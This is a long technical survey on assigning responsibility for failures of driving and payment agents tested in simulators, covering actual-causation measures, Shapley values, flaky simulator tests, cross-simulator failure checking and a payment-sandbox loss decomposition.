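In the U-turn crash, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the collision by stopping. Chockler and Halpern's measure, which counts changes, gives each a degree of 1, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If both had needed to stop, as with the wrong file and the full disk, each would get 1/2 under either measure. So Chockler and Halpern's measure, unlike the Shapley value, distinguishes a failure that one repair would have prevented from one that would have taken two repairs to prevent. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as a bill for damage.

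Computing it requires evaluating every group of vehicles, and the number of groups doubles with each added vehicle. For busy roads, Niu and colleagues propose keeping only the vehicles that could have made the crash less likely by changing one of their own actions. Like the but-for test, this shortcut fails when a crash is overdetermined. If both vehicles had needed to stop to prevent the crash, the shortcut would discard both.

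The Shapley value is one of several power indices, which measure how much influence each member has over a group's decision. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues apply these indices to counterexamples from model checking. In their example, railway switch 1 sends a train to switch 2 or switch 3, and each of those can send it either to its destination or onto an unfinished line. The counterexample is a run in which the train went through switches 1 and 2 onto the unfinished line, without reaching switch 3.

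They determine, for each group of switches, whether the group could have prevented the accident if the other switches on the train's route had kept their recorded settings. Switch 2 could have prevented it alone. Switch 1 could have prevented it only if switch 3 had then sent the train to its destination, and the run doesn't show what switch 3 would have done. The optimistic version of their measure assumes that switch 3 would have sent the train to its destination, and the pessimistic version assumes that it would have caused an accident too. The table compares their results with those of Chockler and Halpern's measure, applied to a model of the three settings.

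| Switch | Shapley value, pessimistic | Changes counted, if switch 3 was set wrongly | Shapley value, optimistic | Changes counted, if switch 3 was set correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If switch 3 was set wrongly, counting changes gives switch 2 twice the degree of each of the others, but its Shapley value is four times theirs. The Shapley values differ more because they also depend on how many groups each switch could turn from failing to succeeding, which is three for switch 2 and one for each of the others. The Banzhaf value, a power index that gives every group equal weight, is 3/4 for switch 2 and 1/4 for each of the others, so the values don't add up to 1.

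The hidden-pedestrian case has the same structure as the railway case. Switch 1 is the simulator's output, which either shows or hides the pedestrian. Switch 2 is the car's choice when it sees an empty lane, and switch 3 is its choice when it sees a pedestrian. On the optimistic assumption, the simulator and the car get 1/2 each. On the pessimistic assumption, the simulator gets only 1/6, because the car might also have hit a visible pedestrian. If we treat the car's two choices as one contributor, the pessimistic values are 1 for the car and 0 for the simulator.

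An evaluator can test these assumptions by replaying the run with the pedestrian visible. If the car brakes, the optimistic values are correct. The train's controllers would have to inspect switch 3 to learn the same thing.

### Components as contributors

Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024), in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, apply the pessimistic version to larger parts of a system, such as its modules. One example is a protocol that sends a message in pieces over an unreliable channel. In the run they examine, the first piece repeatedly fails to get through, and the sender gives up. When they group the states by where the sender is in its program, the point where it waits for an acknowledgement gets 2/3 of the responsibility, although the sender has no choice to make there. When they also group by the state of the channel, all the responsibility falls on the start of transmission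 in the channel, where pieces can be lost. A sandbox that drops messages could make an agent look responsible in the same way if the evaluator groups the states only by what the agent was doing.

Another example shows how far pessimistic values can depart from actual causation. Rebeca fits a window with ordinary glass when she could have chosen rock-proof glass. Ada throws a rock and breaks it. Julia could also have thrown a rock but hasn't. The values are 2/3 for Rebeca and 1/6 each for Ada and Julia, because Rebeca could have saved the window on her own, while Ada and Julia would both have had to hold back. Under the modified definition, the ordinary glass and Ada's throw are but-for causes, and Julia's conduct is not a cause. The values may help Rebeca choose the glass next time, but they poorly reflect who broke the window.

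The values also depend on how the evaluator models the system. In one version of the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in which philosophers share forks, the scheduler determines who acts next and gets all the responsibility. In another version, the philosophers choose a fork before the scheduler selects an action, and the scheduler gets half. Similarly, modelling an agent's tool calls as events that the sandbox selects could shift responsibility from the agent to the sandbox.

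### Whether the agent had a strategy

An evaluator can check whether the agent could have prevented a failure by looking for a strategy that would have prevented it. A strategy is a rule that selects an action in every situation that might arise. Some strategies prevent the failure whatever everyone else does, while others work only if everyone else behaves as expected. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the second, less demanding kind to actual causation.

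One paper divides a causal model's variables into agent variables, which stand for the agents' choices, and environment variables. It then turns the model into a game in which the agents act in the order the equations impose. The paper proves that if a group's actions caused an outcome under Halpern's modified definition, the group had a strategy that would have avoided it, provided that the variables frozen in the witness stay fixed and everyone else acts as the equations prescribe. For a but-for cause, no variables need to be frozen.

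Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, that a group with such a strategy caused the outcome. This needs a qualification, because the group would still have a strategy if we added a bystander, but the minimality condition AC3 excludes the bystander from the cause.

Their example is a car with a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. When a detector signals the obstacle to a driving assistant, the assistant brakes and there is no collision. If the detector fails, the assistant receives no signal and drives on, and the car crashes. In their model, a collision happens only if both the driver and the assistant keep driving. The assistant could therefore have prevented the crash by braking, whatever the driver did, so its failure to brake is a but-for cause. The same is true in the case of the car with the hidden pedestrian.

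However, a strategy in this game can depend on facts the agent can't observe, such as "brake if there is a hidden pedestrian". The car can't follow that rule. A policy that depends only on what the car sees has to treat a hidden pedestrian and an empty road alike. It could brake in both cases, which would prevent the crash whatever the simulator showed, but then the car would never arrive. If the test requires the car to arrive when the road is empty and to avoid hitting the pedestrian when one is hidden, no such policy can meet both requirements. The crash is then poor evidence against the policy, even though the failure to brake was a but-for cause.

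### Causes under partial observation

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* proposes a definition that accounts for what each agent knew. The processes in the title model several agents that act step by step and each observe only part of the situation. An agent's information state contains everything its policy uses to choose an action.

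To apply the definition, one finds a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome, then compares the agent's information state in the real and changed runs for each action. If the two states are the same, the action is part of the cause; otherwise, it is only a condition under which the cause operates. This handles the earlier card-game example, where applying Halpern's definition meant judging a choice against a hand the agent didn't have.

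Such cases were common in simulated games of Goofspiel, the card game in that example. In most games with 12 actions, Halpern's definition misclassified at least two actions by this standard. Correcting these errors and removing unnecessary parts from the combination of cause and witness changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the method used to calculate them.

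For the hidden pedestrian, though, the new definition gives the same result as the old one. Only actions can be causes in this framework, so we have to treat the simulator as an agent that shows or hides the pedestrian. If the car had braked, it would still have seen an empty lane, so its information state is unchanged. Its failure to brake is therefore still a cause, as is the hiding of the pedestrian. The definition has us judge the car on the information it had, but it doesn't require that this information gave the car any reason to brake.

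The definition does make a difference if the simulator reacts to the agent. Suppose a program that generates difficult tests waits for the car to choose a lane and then puts a pedestrian in front of it. The car chooses the left lane and crashes. Under Halpern's modified definition, we can keep the pedestrian in the left lane while moving the car to the right lane, so the car's choice of lane is a cause. But if the car had chosen the right lane, the program would have put the pedestrian there. Under the new definition, only the program's placement of the pedestrian is a cause. This case adapts one from the same work, in which an assassin sees whether a bodyguard has put the antidote in the water or the wine and poisons the other drink.

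The work also identifies a weakness in the adapted formula for degree of responsibility. Suppose an agent deletes a table and would have deleted it at the next step if it hadn't already done so. To show that the first deletion caused the failure, we have to hold the next step fixed, so the agent's degree falls from 1 to 1/2 because it would have made the mistake anyway. The proposed replacement doesn't count the agent's own actions among the variables held fixed, so the degree stays at 1.

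If the policy or the environment is partly random, two causal models can give all the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular run. The cause an evaluator identifies can therefore depend on the choice of model. In a sandbox, unlike on a real road, the evaluator can save the random draws and reuse them in a replay.

### What the agent should have known

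Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for the agent's uncertainty. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But before the shots, each had a 1 in 10 chance of killing the prisoner, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

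Suppose that one in 10,000 lanes that look empty to the car contains a pedestrian it can't see. The car's degree of blame for driving on is then 0.0001, although its degree of responsibility in this run is 1. Degree of blame is the only measure considered so far that gives the car a value close to 0.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame for the death is 0 if we use what the doctor believed. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have known about the side effect, because the medical literature documents it, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high by that standard.

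An evaluator can apply the same standard to the car. If a parked van near a school had hidden the pedestrian, the van would have been a visible warning, and a competent driver would have slowed down. If the chance of a pedestrian behind such a van is 1 in 50, the degree of blame for driving on at full speed is 0.02, which is 200 times higher. A rendering fault gives no such warning unless another sensor contradicts the camera. If the simulator left the pedestrian out of the camera image but included them in the laser scanner's data, the policy had evidence it failed to use.

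A degree of blame of 0.02 sounds small for a car that might kill someone. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the consequences of alternative actions, so their measure doesn't weigh the pedestrian's life against a few seconds' delay. The evaluator therefore needs a separate standard for how much risk is acceptable. The measure is also hard to apply to the simulator, which has no beliefs, so the evaluator would have to use what its developers knew, or should have known, about the fault.

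All these measures require a record of how the environment behaved. Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues, in *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains*, consider logs that contain only the agent's actions. An action "certainly causes" an effect if it is a cause in every possible run where the effect occurs, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause in at least one. In their example, a robot passes through two risky locations and ends up vulnerable to interference. The move to the first location is certainly a cause, because the robot either became vulnerable there or had to pass through it to reach the second. The move to the second is only possibly a cause.

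Rostamigiv and colleagues don't count the environment's responses as causes, and they question whether blaming nature is reasonable. Looking for a fault in a simulator is reasonable, because somebody built it and can repair it. But if the log contains the car's actions and not the images it received, driving on is certainly a cause of the crash, and this logic can't identify the hidden pedestrian as another cause. The evaluator therefore has to record both what the simulator showed the car and what was on the road.

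## Driving simulators that disagree about the same test

An evaluator who suspects a simulator fault but can't find it in the logs can run the same test in a different simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives an example with a lane-keeping system, a neural network that steers a car using camera images. The 70-metre test road bends sharply right, sharply left and gently right. The car stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in two others, Donkey and BeamNG. The network and the road are the same each time, so the difference must come from the simulators or from chance.

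BeamNG models a car as points joined by springs, so its body can bend, while Udacity and Donkey treat it as rigid. Rigid models reproduce basic motion but are inaccurate for crashes and inertia, as Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. The simulators also draw the road differently, which affects a network that steers by camera. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car couldn't steer as sharply in Udacity as in the other two. They list simulator bugs and poor synchronization with the testing software as other possible sources of disagreement, but didn't trace the causes because that would have meant debugging the simulators' code.

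Afzal, Katz and colleagues (2020) had already found such problems when they surveyed 82 robotics developers for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*. The developers' complaints included unrealistic physics, timing errors and unrepeatable runs.

### Tests that change their result

Before comparing simulators, an evaluator has to check whether each one gives the same result when a test is repeated. Testers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) call this hard flakiness, and use soft flakiness for changes in a measured value, such as the shortest distance to another car, whether or not the verdict changes. Across five set-ups using BeamNG and CARLA, the rate of hard flakiness ranged from 1 to 74 per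 cent, and 4 to 68 per cent of tests showed notable soft flakiness. In one CARLA test, the car avoids a bicycle on one run and hits it on another, and both runs look realistic. In a different test, the car drives normally on one run but on another veers off the road, enters a parking lot and crashes into a building.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) locates the source of such variation by finding the first difference between two runs of the same scenario. Each run alternates between observations, which the simulator produces, and actions, which the driving system chooses. The variation began in the simulator if an observation differs first, and in the driving system if an action differs after identical observations.

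In CARLA, all 220 scenarios varied between runs, and in 217 of them the first difference appeared within the first three observations. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 71 of 1,500 scenarios varied. The simulator started the variation in 62 of these and the driving system in nine. Most of the variation therefore began while the simulator was setting up the scene.

Many of these differences had no effect on the result. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each scenario ten times and counted it as flaky if the number of violations changed, even if a car crashed once on one run and twice on another. By this definition, 96 of the 220 CARLA scenarios (43.6 per cent) and 3 of the 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios were flaky. They used different driving systems and scenarios in the two simulators, so the rates don't show which simulator is better.

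The first difference between runs shows where the variation began, but not whether the agent or the simulator was at fault. In one flaky scenario, another car cuts in front of the tested car on a motorway. In one run, the other car gets ahead first, and the collision is severe enough to end the test. In another, it stays further back, and the tested car recovers from a milder collision. The simulator accounts for the difference between the runs, but the tested car collided both times, so its policy may still have a weakness.

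Variation can also arise between the parts of a driving system. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, consists of modules that send each other messages. Its planning module always produces the same plan from the same input, but the messages arrive at slightly different times on each run. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages, worked out which ones the planner had used for each plan, and reran the planner alone on those messages. Of 658 collisions, only 471 recurred in all nine reruns of the full simulation, whereas the planner run alone reproduced the faulty plan every time.

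This replay shows that the planner chooses a dangerous path when it receives those messages, but not whether it should have received them. The messages travel inside the driving system, so a late one may be the agent's fault, but an overloaded test computer could also have delayed it.

### Shortening a flaky test

Engineers often simplify a failing test by delta debugging. They remove part of the input, rerun the test and keep the shorter version if it still fails. They stop when removing any one of the remaining elements makes the failure disappear. But if the test is flaky, they can't conclude from one passing rerun that the removed part mattered.

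Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, therefore repeat the runs and check statistically whether the shorter test still produces the same kind of failure. A faster version of their method tries several cuts before doing the full check, and restores an earlier version if the check fails. They tested the approach on three systems whose randomness comes from different places:

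- a lift controller that uses a randomized search to assign lifts to passengers
- a wheeled robot whose simulator and messaging software vary from run to run
- a robot arm whose policy turns random noise into movements.

The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Valle and colleagues explain that the cuts remove parts of the run that added irrelevant variation. Shortened tests are therefore useful for replays, but an evaluator should measure their failure rates on fresh runs, because a search that keeps whichever versions failed will keep some that failed by luck.

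The stopping rule resembles the minimality condition in Halpern's definition, but it only tests removing one element at a time, whereas Halpern's condition rules out every smaller part. The elements are also all inputs. In the lift example, delta debugging can reduce a day with thousands of passengers to the few whose calls triggered a bad decision, but the engineer still has to decide whether the controller should have coped with those calls.

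### How MultiSim searches for agreement

Sorokin and colleagues wrote a program called MultiSim to find failures that don't depend on one simulator. It uses two simulators for the search and keeps a third for checking the results:

1. The program generates 20 random roads, each defined by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. It runs the car on every road in both simulators and records the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane. More than 2.2 metres counts as a failure.
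3. It ranks the roads, favouring those where the car strays far in both simulators, where the two distances are similar, and which differ from roads it has already tried.
4. It swaps sections between the best roads, changes some angles and lengths, replaces some of the weakest roads with random ones, and returns to step 2.
5. When the time runs out, usually after six hours, it keeps the roads on which the car failed in both simulators.

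Sorokin and colleagues then group the failing roads by the sharpness and number of their bends, choose up to three from each group, and run each one five times in the third simulator, Udacity. They call a failure valid only if it recurs all five times. The failure on the 70-metre road is invalid by this rule because the car stayed in its lane in Udacity.

Across three lane-keeping systems, 70 per cent of the MultiSim failures that were checked were valid, compared with 47 per cent for searches in one simulator. An earlier method, digital siblings, reached 65 per cent. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which searches separately in each of two simulators, runs each simulator's tests in the other, and then combines the results. For a group of similar roads, it multiplies the two failure probabilities, so if the car fails on half of the roads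 in one simulator and 40 per cent in the other, the combined value is 20 per cent. MultiSim compares the simulators during the search, so it spends less time refining roads that cause failures in only one.

The comparison with single-simulator searches favours MultiSim partly because MultiSim's failures have to recur in fewer runs. A failure from a single-simulator search has to recur in ten runs, five in each of the other two simulators, while a MultiSim failure has already occurred in two simulators and has to recur in only five runs. If a real weakness makes the car fail 90 per cent of the time, the car will fail in all five runs with probability 0.59, but in all ten with probability 0.35. Single-simulator searches also found more failures in total. For one lane-keeping system, the search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators. MultiSim's advantage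 in that case is that engineers have fewer doubtful failures to examine.

Requiring a failure on every run also discards many flaky failures. Amini and colleagues instead kept the worst result from several reruns in their experiments, which revealed between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once. A car that leaves its lane on half of its runs has a 97 per cent chance of failing at least once in five runs, but only a 3 per cent chance of failing all five.

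The share of valid failures averaged 70 per cent but varied widely between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99 per cent of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98 per cent for ViT, but only 26 per cent for TCP, the third lane-keeping system. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figure for TCP was 80 per cent. For the two highest rates, Udacity was the third simulator, used to confirm the failures, and Sorokin and colleagues suggest that it may have confirmed so many because the car's steering is weaker there. If so, those rates are less impressive than they look, because a simulator where the car struggles with bends will confirm failures on bends even when the policy is sound.

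### Predicting disagreement

Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier on earlier runs to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would disagree about it. To avoid wasting time on conflicting results, they had MultiSim skip any road whose predicted probability of disagreement was above 0.7. The table gives the results for BeamNG and Donkey.

| Lane-keeping system | Valid failures per search, without and with prediction | Share of checked failures that were valid, without and with prediction |
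| --- | --- | --- |
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 98.5% → 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 → 15.8 | 98.1% → 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 25.9% → 44.3% |

The number of valid failures rose by 38 per cent on average, but nearly all of the increase came from TCP, where the number doubled. The predictor helped most where the simulators had been a poor match for the system. For DAVE-2, the predictor slightly lowered the share of valid failures.

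### Swapping the simulator as an intervention

Sorokin and colleagues' method fits easily into the theory of actual causation, though they don't use that theory. Let S be the simulator, and let F = 1 if the car leaves its lane. On the 70-metre road, F = 1 with S = BeamNG, and changing S to Udacity gives F = 0. If these results are stable across reruns, the choice of BeamNG is a but-for cause of the failure.

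Swapping simulators is a very coarse intervention because it changes the physics, the images, the car's steering and the timing all at once. To find out which mattered, an evaluator would have to change one at a time, for example by giving the car in BeamNG the weaker steering it has in Udacity. The swap also doesn't establish that BeamNG is wrong, since Udacity's physics could be unrealistic and the pass an artifact. It doesn't clear the policy either. If a better network would have stayed in the lane in BeamNG, the network's steering is also a but-for cause of the failure.

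Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving system, which can be wrong if the simulators share a fault. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine, so an error in the engine could affect both. All three simulators also receive the same road and apply the same limit of 2.2 metres. If the program generates a bend that no car could follow, the car will leave its lane in all of them, and the failure will count as valid even though the test caused it.

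Suppose each of three simulators wrongly fails a sound policy on 10 per cent of roads. If these errors are independent, all three will fail the policy on one road in 1,000. If half of each simulator's errors come from a shared fault, all three will fail it on at least 50 roads in 1,000. Adding more simulators with the same fault would not bring the figure below 50.

Simulators can also agree by coincidence. MultiSim compares only the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane, not where on the road it occurred. The car could leave the lane at the first bend in BeamNG because of poor grip and at the last bend in Donkey because of a delayed image, and MultiSim would count the two failures as agreement.

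An evaluator can test the policy more directly by keeping the simulator and changing the driver. Sorokin and colleagues trained the networks on data from an autopilot that drove in all three simulators. An evaluator could have this autopilot drive the roads where a network failed. If the autopilot stays in its lane, the road is drivable and the network's steering is a but-for cause of the failure.

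The opposite inference, that the policy isn't at fault when it fails in only some simulators, is just as uncertain. In Donkey and Udacity, TCP sometimes drove straight on where a sharp left bend led into a sharp right one. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that it treated the visible road beyond the bends as a continuation of its own path. TCP stayed in its lane in BeamNG, so the failure is invalid under their rule. But a real road could present the same misleading view, so a developer would want to know about the failure.

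Some disagreements come from small differences near the pass/fail limit. The classifier tended to predict disagreement for roads on the border between those the car could handle and those it couldn't. If the car strays 2.1 metres in one simulator and 2.3 in another, and the limit lies between them, the verdicts are opposite. Comparing the distances as well as the verdicts would show that the policy has little margin on that road.

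### Simplified simulators and real vehicles

Disagreement means something different when one simulator is simplified on purpose. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines fast, simplified simulators with slow, detailed ones. In its emergency-braking test, the simplified simulator gives the driving system the pedestrian's exact position, while in the detailed simulator, CARLA, the system has to detect the pedestrian with a laser scanner.

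The two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. Most of these shared verdicts were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios. When they disagreed, usually only the detailed simulator reported a failure. These failures would be invalid under MultiSim's rule, but SimFusion treats them as the ones worth finding, since a system may pass in the simplified simulator only because it doesn't have to detect anything there. MultiSim's rule makes more sense for simulators with equivalent capabilities, and Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco define it for those.

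SimFusion runs a scenario in the simplified simulator if a classifier predicts with enough confidence that the two simulators will agree, and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same testing time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures, all confirmed in the detailed simulator, as a search that used only the detailed simulator. It found only 17 to 22 per cent more than a version that chose between the simulators at random, which suggests that most of the gain comes from running some scenarios in the faster, simplified simulator rather than from the classifier's choices.

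The faster simulator can miss failures that the detailed one finds. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the emergency-braking test, 20 per cent failed, and in a motorway test, 16 per cent failed. They treat the detailed simulator, CARLA, as the correct one, although Osikowicz and colleagues found many flaky scenarios in it.

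Only tests on a real vehicle can settle which simulator is right, and they are rare. *SensoDat* (2024) reports that drone tests differed between simulation and the real world, and also between simulated runs. Biagiola and colleagues evaluated their digital siblings against a simulated model of a real one-sixteenth-scale electric car. BeamNG and Udacity together predicted failures in this model better than either did alone. The comparison was still with a simulation, but Biagiola and colleagues cite a study of three lane-keeping networks that found no statistically significant difference between their steering angles in the model and on the real car. Similar steering overall doesn't guarantee that the model and the car leave their lanes on the same roads, but it is better evidence than agreement among simulators that nobody has compared with a real vehicle.

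Donkey is the simulator with that model, but MultiSim treats it as no more reliable than the other two. A team building the small car would have good reason to trust Donkey's result on the 70-metre road and investigate the failure, even though the car stayed in its lane in Udacity.

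## A payment agent and the messages it never received

Sorokin and colleagues couldn't tell which simulator was wrong about the 70-metre road, partly because nobody had a list of the simulators' defects. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) uses a payment sandbox that has such a list. A program generates every fault from a recorded random seed, so an evaluator can remove any one fault and rerun the episode with everything else unchanged.

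The sandbox comes from an earlier benchmark, *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026). Each episode concerns one customer's order. The merchant has already submitted a capture, a request to collect money that the customer's bank has approved, and the capture later settles or fails. A hidden log records what really happens. The payment processor, the accounting ledger, the order-tracking software and the bank's statement feed receive messages about it, which can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all. The ledger can also post only half of an entry, and a system can return an out-of-date reading. The agent sees four records that may contradict each other and has to decide whether to ship the goods, refund the customer, collect the money again, wait or hand the case to a human analyst.

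The grader takes the merchant's final cash and subtracts the cost of any goods shipped, anything owed to the customer, dispute fees and the analyst's fee. The loss is the difference between this figure and the result of a reference policy that knows in advance when and how the capture will resolve. Goods cost 60 per cent of the order's value, a dispute costs $25 and an analyst costs $18. Sharma chose these as plausible round numbers and didn't take them from a real merchant's books.

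The agent can also query the hidden log directly with a tool called the probe, which is available to every policy. Message faults don't affect the probe, but it returns "unknown" until the capture has settled or failed. Using it takes five seconds of simulated time, while reading a system takes one. One hand-written policy, the finality gate, takes no irreversible action until the probe reports that the capture has settled or failed. Another, the ReAct loop, uses fixed rules and no language model to alternate between looking and acting, and relies on the four systems' own records.

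### The causal model

The context consists of the case C (the order's value, when and how the capture resolves, and whether a second attempt would work) and the set of message faults F. Everything else follows in order:

1. The case and the faults determine the delivery schedule, S = schedule(C, F), which states what message reaches which system and when.
2. The messages that have arrived determine what each system shows at each moment.
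3. The policy π chooses each action from the history of what it has done and seen, Aₖ = π(Hₖ₋₁).
4. The actions determine the effects E, meaning the money and goods that actually move.
5. The loss is L = R − position(C, E), where R is the reference policy's result. R stays the same when the evaluator repairs a message.

An evaluator can intervene in two ways. Repairing a message means rebuilding the schedule without one fault and running the same policy again. Substituting a decision means forcing a different action at one step, from a menu of seven, and letting the policy continue. Since the policy and the sandbox are both deterministic, one replay gives the exact answer. (Strictly, Halpern's definition allows only endogenous variables to be causes, so applying it here requires a separate variable for each fault that takes its value from the context. The calculations stay the same.)

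Faults in this model change only what the agent can see. They never move money directly, so every loss they cause happens through one of the agent's decisions. A method that examines only decisions will usually find one the agent could have changed to avoid the loss, whatever went wrong with the messages.

### From a delivery schedule to single messages

A settlement message failing to reach the processor is an event that can be a cause, whereas message loss being switched on is only a sandbox setting. To identify such events, Sharma compares the actual schedule with the schedule the same case would have had without faults. Each difference is a separate fault that the evaluator can repair, and repairing all of them restores the fault-free schedule exactly. Episodes have 7.6 such faults on average and at most 12.

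An earlier version generated a separate schedule for each type of fault, such as one with only delays and another with only duplicates, and then combined the differences. The combination failed to reproduce the actual schedule in 199 of 240 episodes because the types of fault depend on each other. For example, the sandbox times a duplicate from the arrival of the original, so delaying the original also delays the duplicate. It swaps two messages only if they arrive within a minute of each other, and a delay can bring them close enough. Reordering seemed never to happen when Sharma tested it in isolation, but with the other faults present it accounted for a fifth of the messages that arrived at the wrong time.

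This matters to anyone who tests a sandbox by switching on one kind of fault at a time, because the faults that occur together in a full run may differ from those in the separate tests.

### The $28.00 episode

In the episode Sharma follows in detail, a customer orders $24.99 of goods and the ReAct loop handles the case. The capture settles, but the message reporting this to the processor is lost, one of seven faults in the schedule. The ReAct loop keeps checking the processor, never finds a settlement, and hands the case to an analyst. The merchant finishes $28.00 behind the reference: about $10 in profit on the sale plus $18 for the analyst.

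Replays show that two of the seven faults matter: the missing message to the processor and a reordering at the bank feed. Repairing either one alone removes the whole loss, probably because the policy needed to see the payment in only one of two places, and the two faults together hid it in both. Each of these two faults is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value, which averages each fault's effect over all orders of adding them, is $14.00 for each of the two and zero for the other five.

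The $14.00 for a reordering is surprising, because reordering changed no policy's decisions in FinalityBench. The "reordering" label may be misleading, because repairing a message returns it to the time it would have arrived without any faults, which can undo a delay as well as the swap.

A method that can vary only the agent's steps gives a different answer for the same episode: the agent should have shipped the goods at the first step, and not doing so cost the whole $28.00. This is correct by the but-for test, since shipping at once would have avoided the loss, but the agent had no evidence then that the money would arrive. It was like Bob, who could have defused the bomb if he had happened to enter the right 100-digit code.

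Sharma's benchmark suggests what would happen to an agent that always followed this advice. It includes 45 pairs of tasks in which the four systems show the same thing when the agent takes over and the probe returns "unknown", but one capture later settles and the other fails. A policy called "optimistic", which ships as soon as the ledger shows any activity, loses an average of $113.07 when the capture settles and $393.99 when it fails. Because most captures in the benchmark settle, this policy has the second-highest accuracy of the eight that get no advance information, at 65.7 per cent, but it has the highest average loss of all on the pairs.

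### Whether the agent had a chance

To introduce the problem, Sharma describes an agent that "never had a chance" because a settlement message went missing. The phrase fits the car that couldn't see the hidden pedestrian, but it is too strong for this sandbox, where the ReAct loop could have used the probe. The finality gate used it and handled every lost-settlement task correctly.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the question more precisely. It gives false information to language-model agents that handle retail and airline tasks, for instance by having a tool report a successful booking change that never took place. It then checks whether contrary evidence could have reached the agent before the agent first used the false information, and whether it did in that run. The first answer depends on the test, and the second also depends on what the agent chose to look up. In 44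 runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point, before the first use in 17 runs and only afterwards in 27.

In the $28.00 episode, the distinction separates the fault from the policy's contribution. The probe could have supplied the evidence in time, but the evidence never reached the agent because the policy didn't request it. An evaluator who records only the missing message would overlook the policy's contribution.

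### Dividing a loss into three terms

To divide a loss between agent and environment, Sharma compares the policy π with π*, the best available policy that has no advance information, which here is the finality gate. Let w be the world as it was and w₀ the same case with every message repaired. Then

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π*, w₀)] + L(π*, w₀).

The first term is the infrastructure effect, the amount that repairing all the messages would save. The second is the policy differential, the amount that switching to the better policy would then save. The third is the residual, the amount that the better policy would still lose with perfect messages. The middle quantities cancel, so the three terms always add up to the loss. In the $28.00 episode, neither the ReAct loop nor the finality gate would have lost anything with perfect messages, so the terms are $28.00, $0 and $0.

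The first two terms can be negative, so they aren't shares of the loss. The infrastructure effect is negative when faults help the policy. Over all of its episodes, the optimistic policy has an infrastructure effect of −6.8 per cent of its loss, because it ships at the first sign of payment and faults sometimes keep it from receiving a message that would have prompted a bad shipment. The policy differential is negative when the policy does better than the finality gate on a task, which can happen when an early shipment happens to turn out well. The differential was negative in 6.9 per cent of episodes, and its lowest value was −$1,442.60.

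The residual is largest for orders whose payment resolves only after the shipping deadline. Perfect messages would not help with these orders, because there is no outcome to report before the deadline. The residual also depends on the reference policy. If somebody wrote a better policy than the finality gate, part of the residual would be counted as policy differential for every other policy.

### Repairing the faults first or replacing the policy first

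The formula repairs the messages before it replaces the policy. An invented example, not from Sharma's paper, shows how much this order matters. Suppose a policy loses 100 when a fault is present and nothing otherwise, while a better policy loses nothing in either case.

| | Fault present | Fault repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 100 | 0 |
| Better policy | 0 | 0 |

If we repair the fault first, the loss falls from 100 to 0 and replacing the policy reduces it no further, so we attribute 100 to the infrastructure and 0 to the policy. If we replace the policy first, the loss also falls to 0 before we repair the fault, and an equally exact calculation attributes all 100 to the policy.

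The $28.00 episode has this structure. The finality gate ignores the faulty channels, so it would have lost nothing even without the settlement message. Replacing the policy first would therefore attribute the whole $28.00 loss to the ReAct loop.

The same is true of the results for the whole benchmark. Sharma reports the terms with the faults repaired first. The figures for the other order follow from the same data, because the finality gate loses $31.37 on average with or without faults.

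| Policy | Average loss | Faults first: infrastructure / policy | Policy first: infrastructure / policy | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct loop | $134.15 | 59.3% / 17.3% | 0% / 76.6% | 23.4% |
| Rule-based | $213.63 | 75.1% / 10.2% | 0% / 85.3% | 14.7% |
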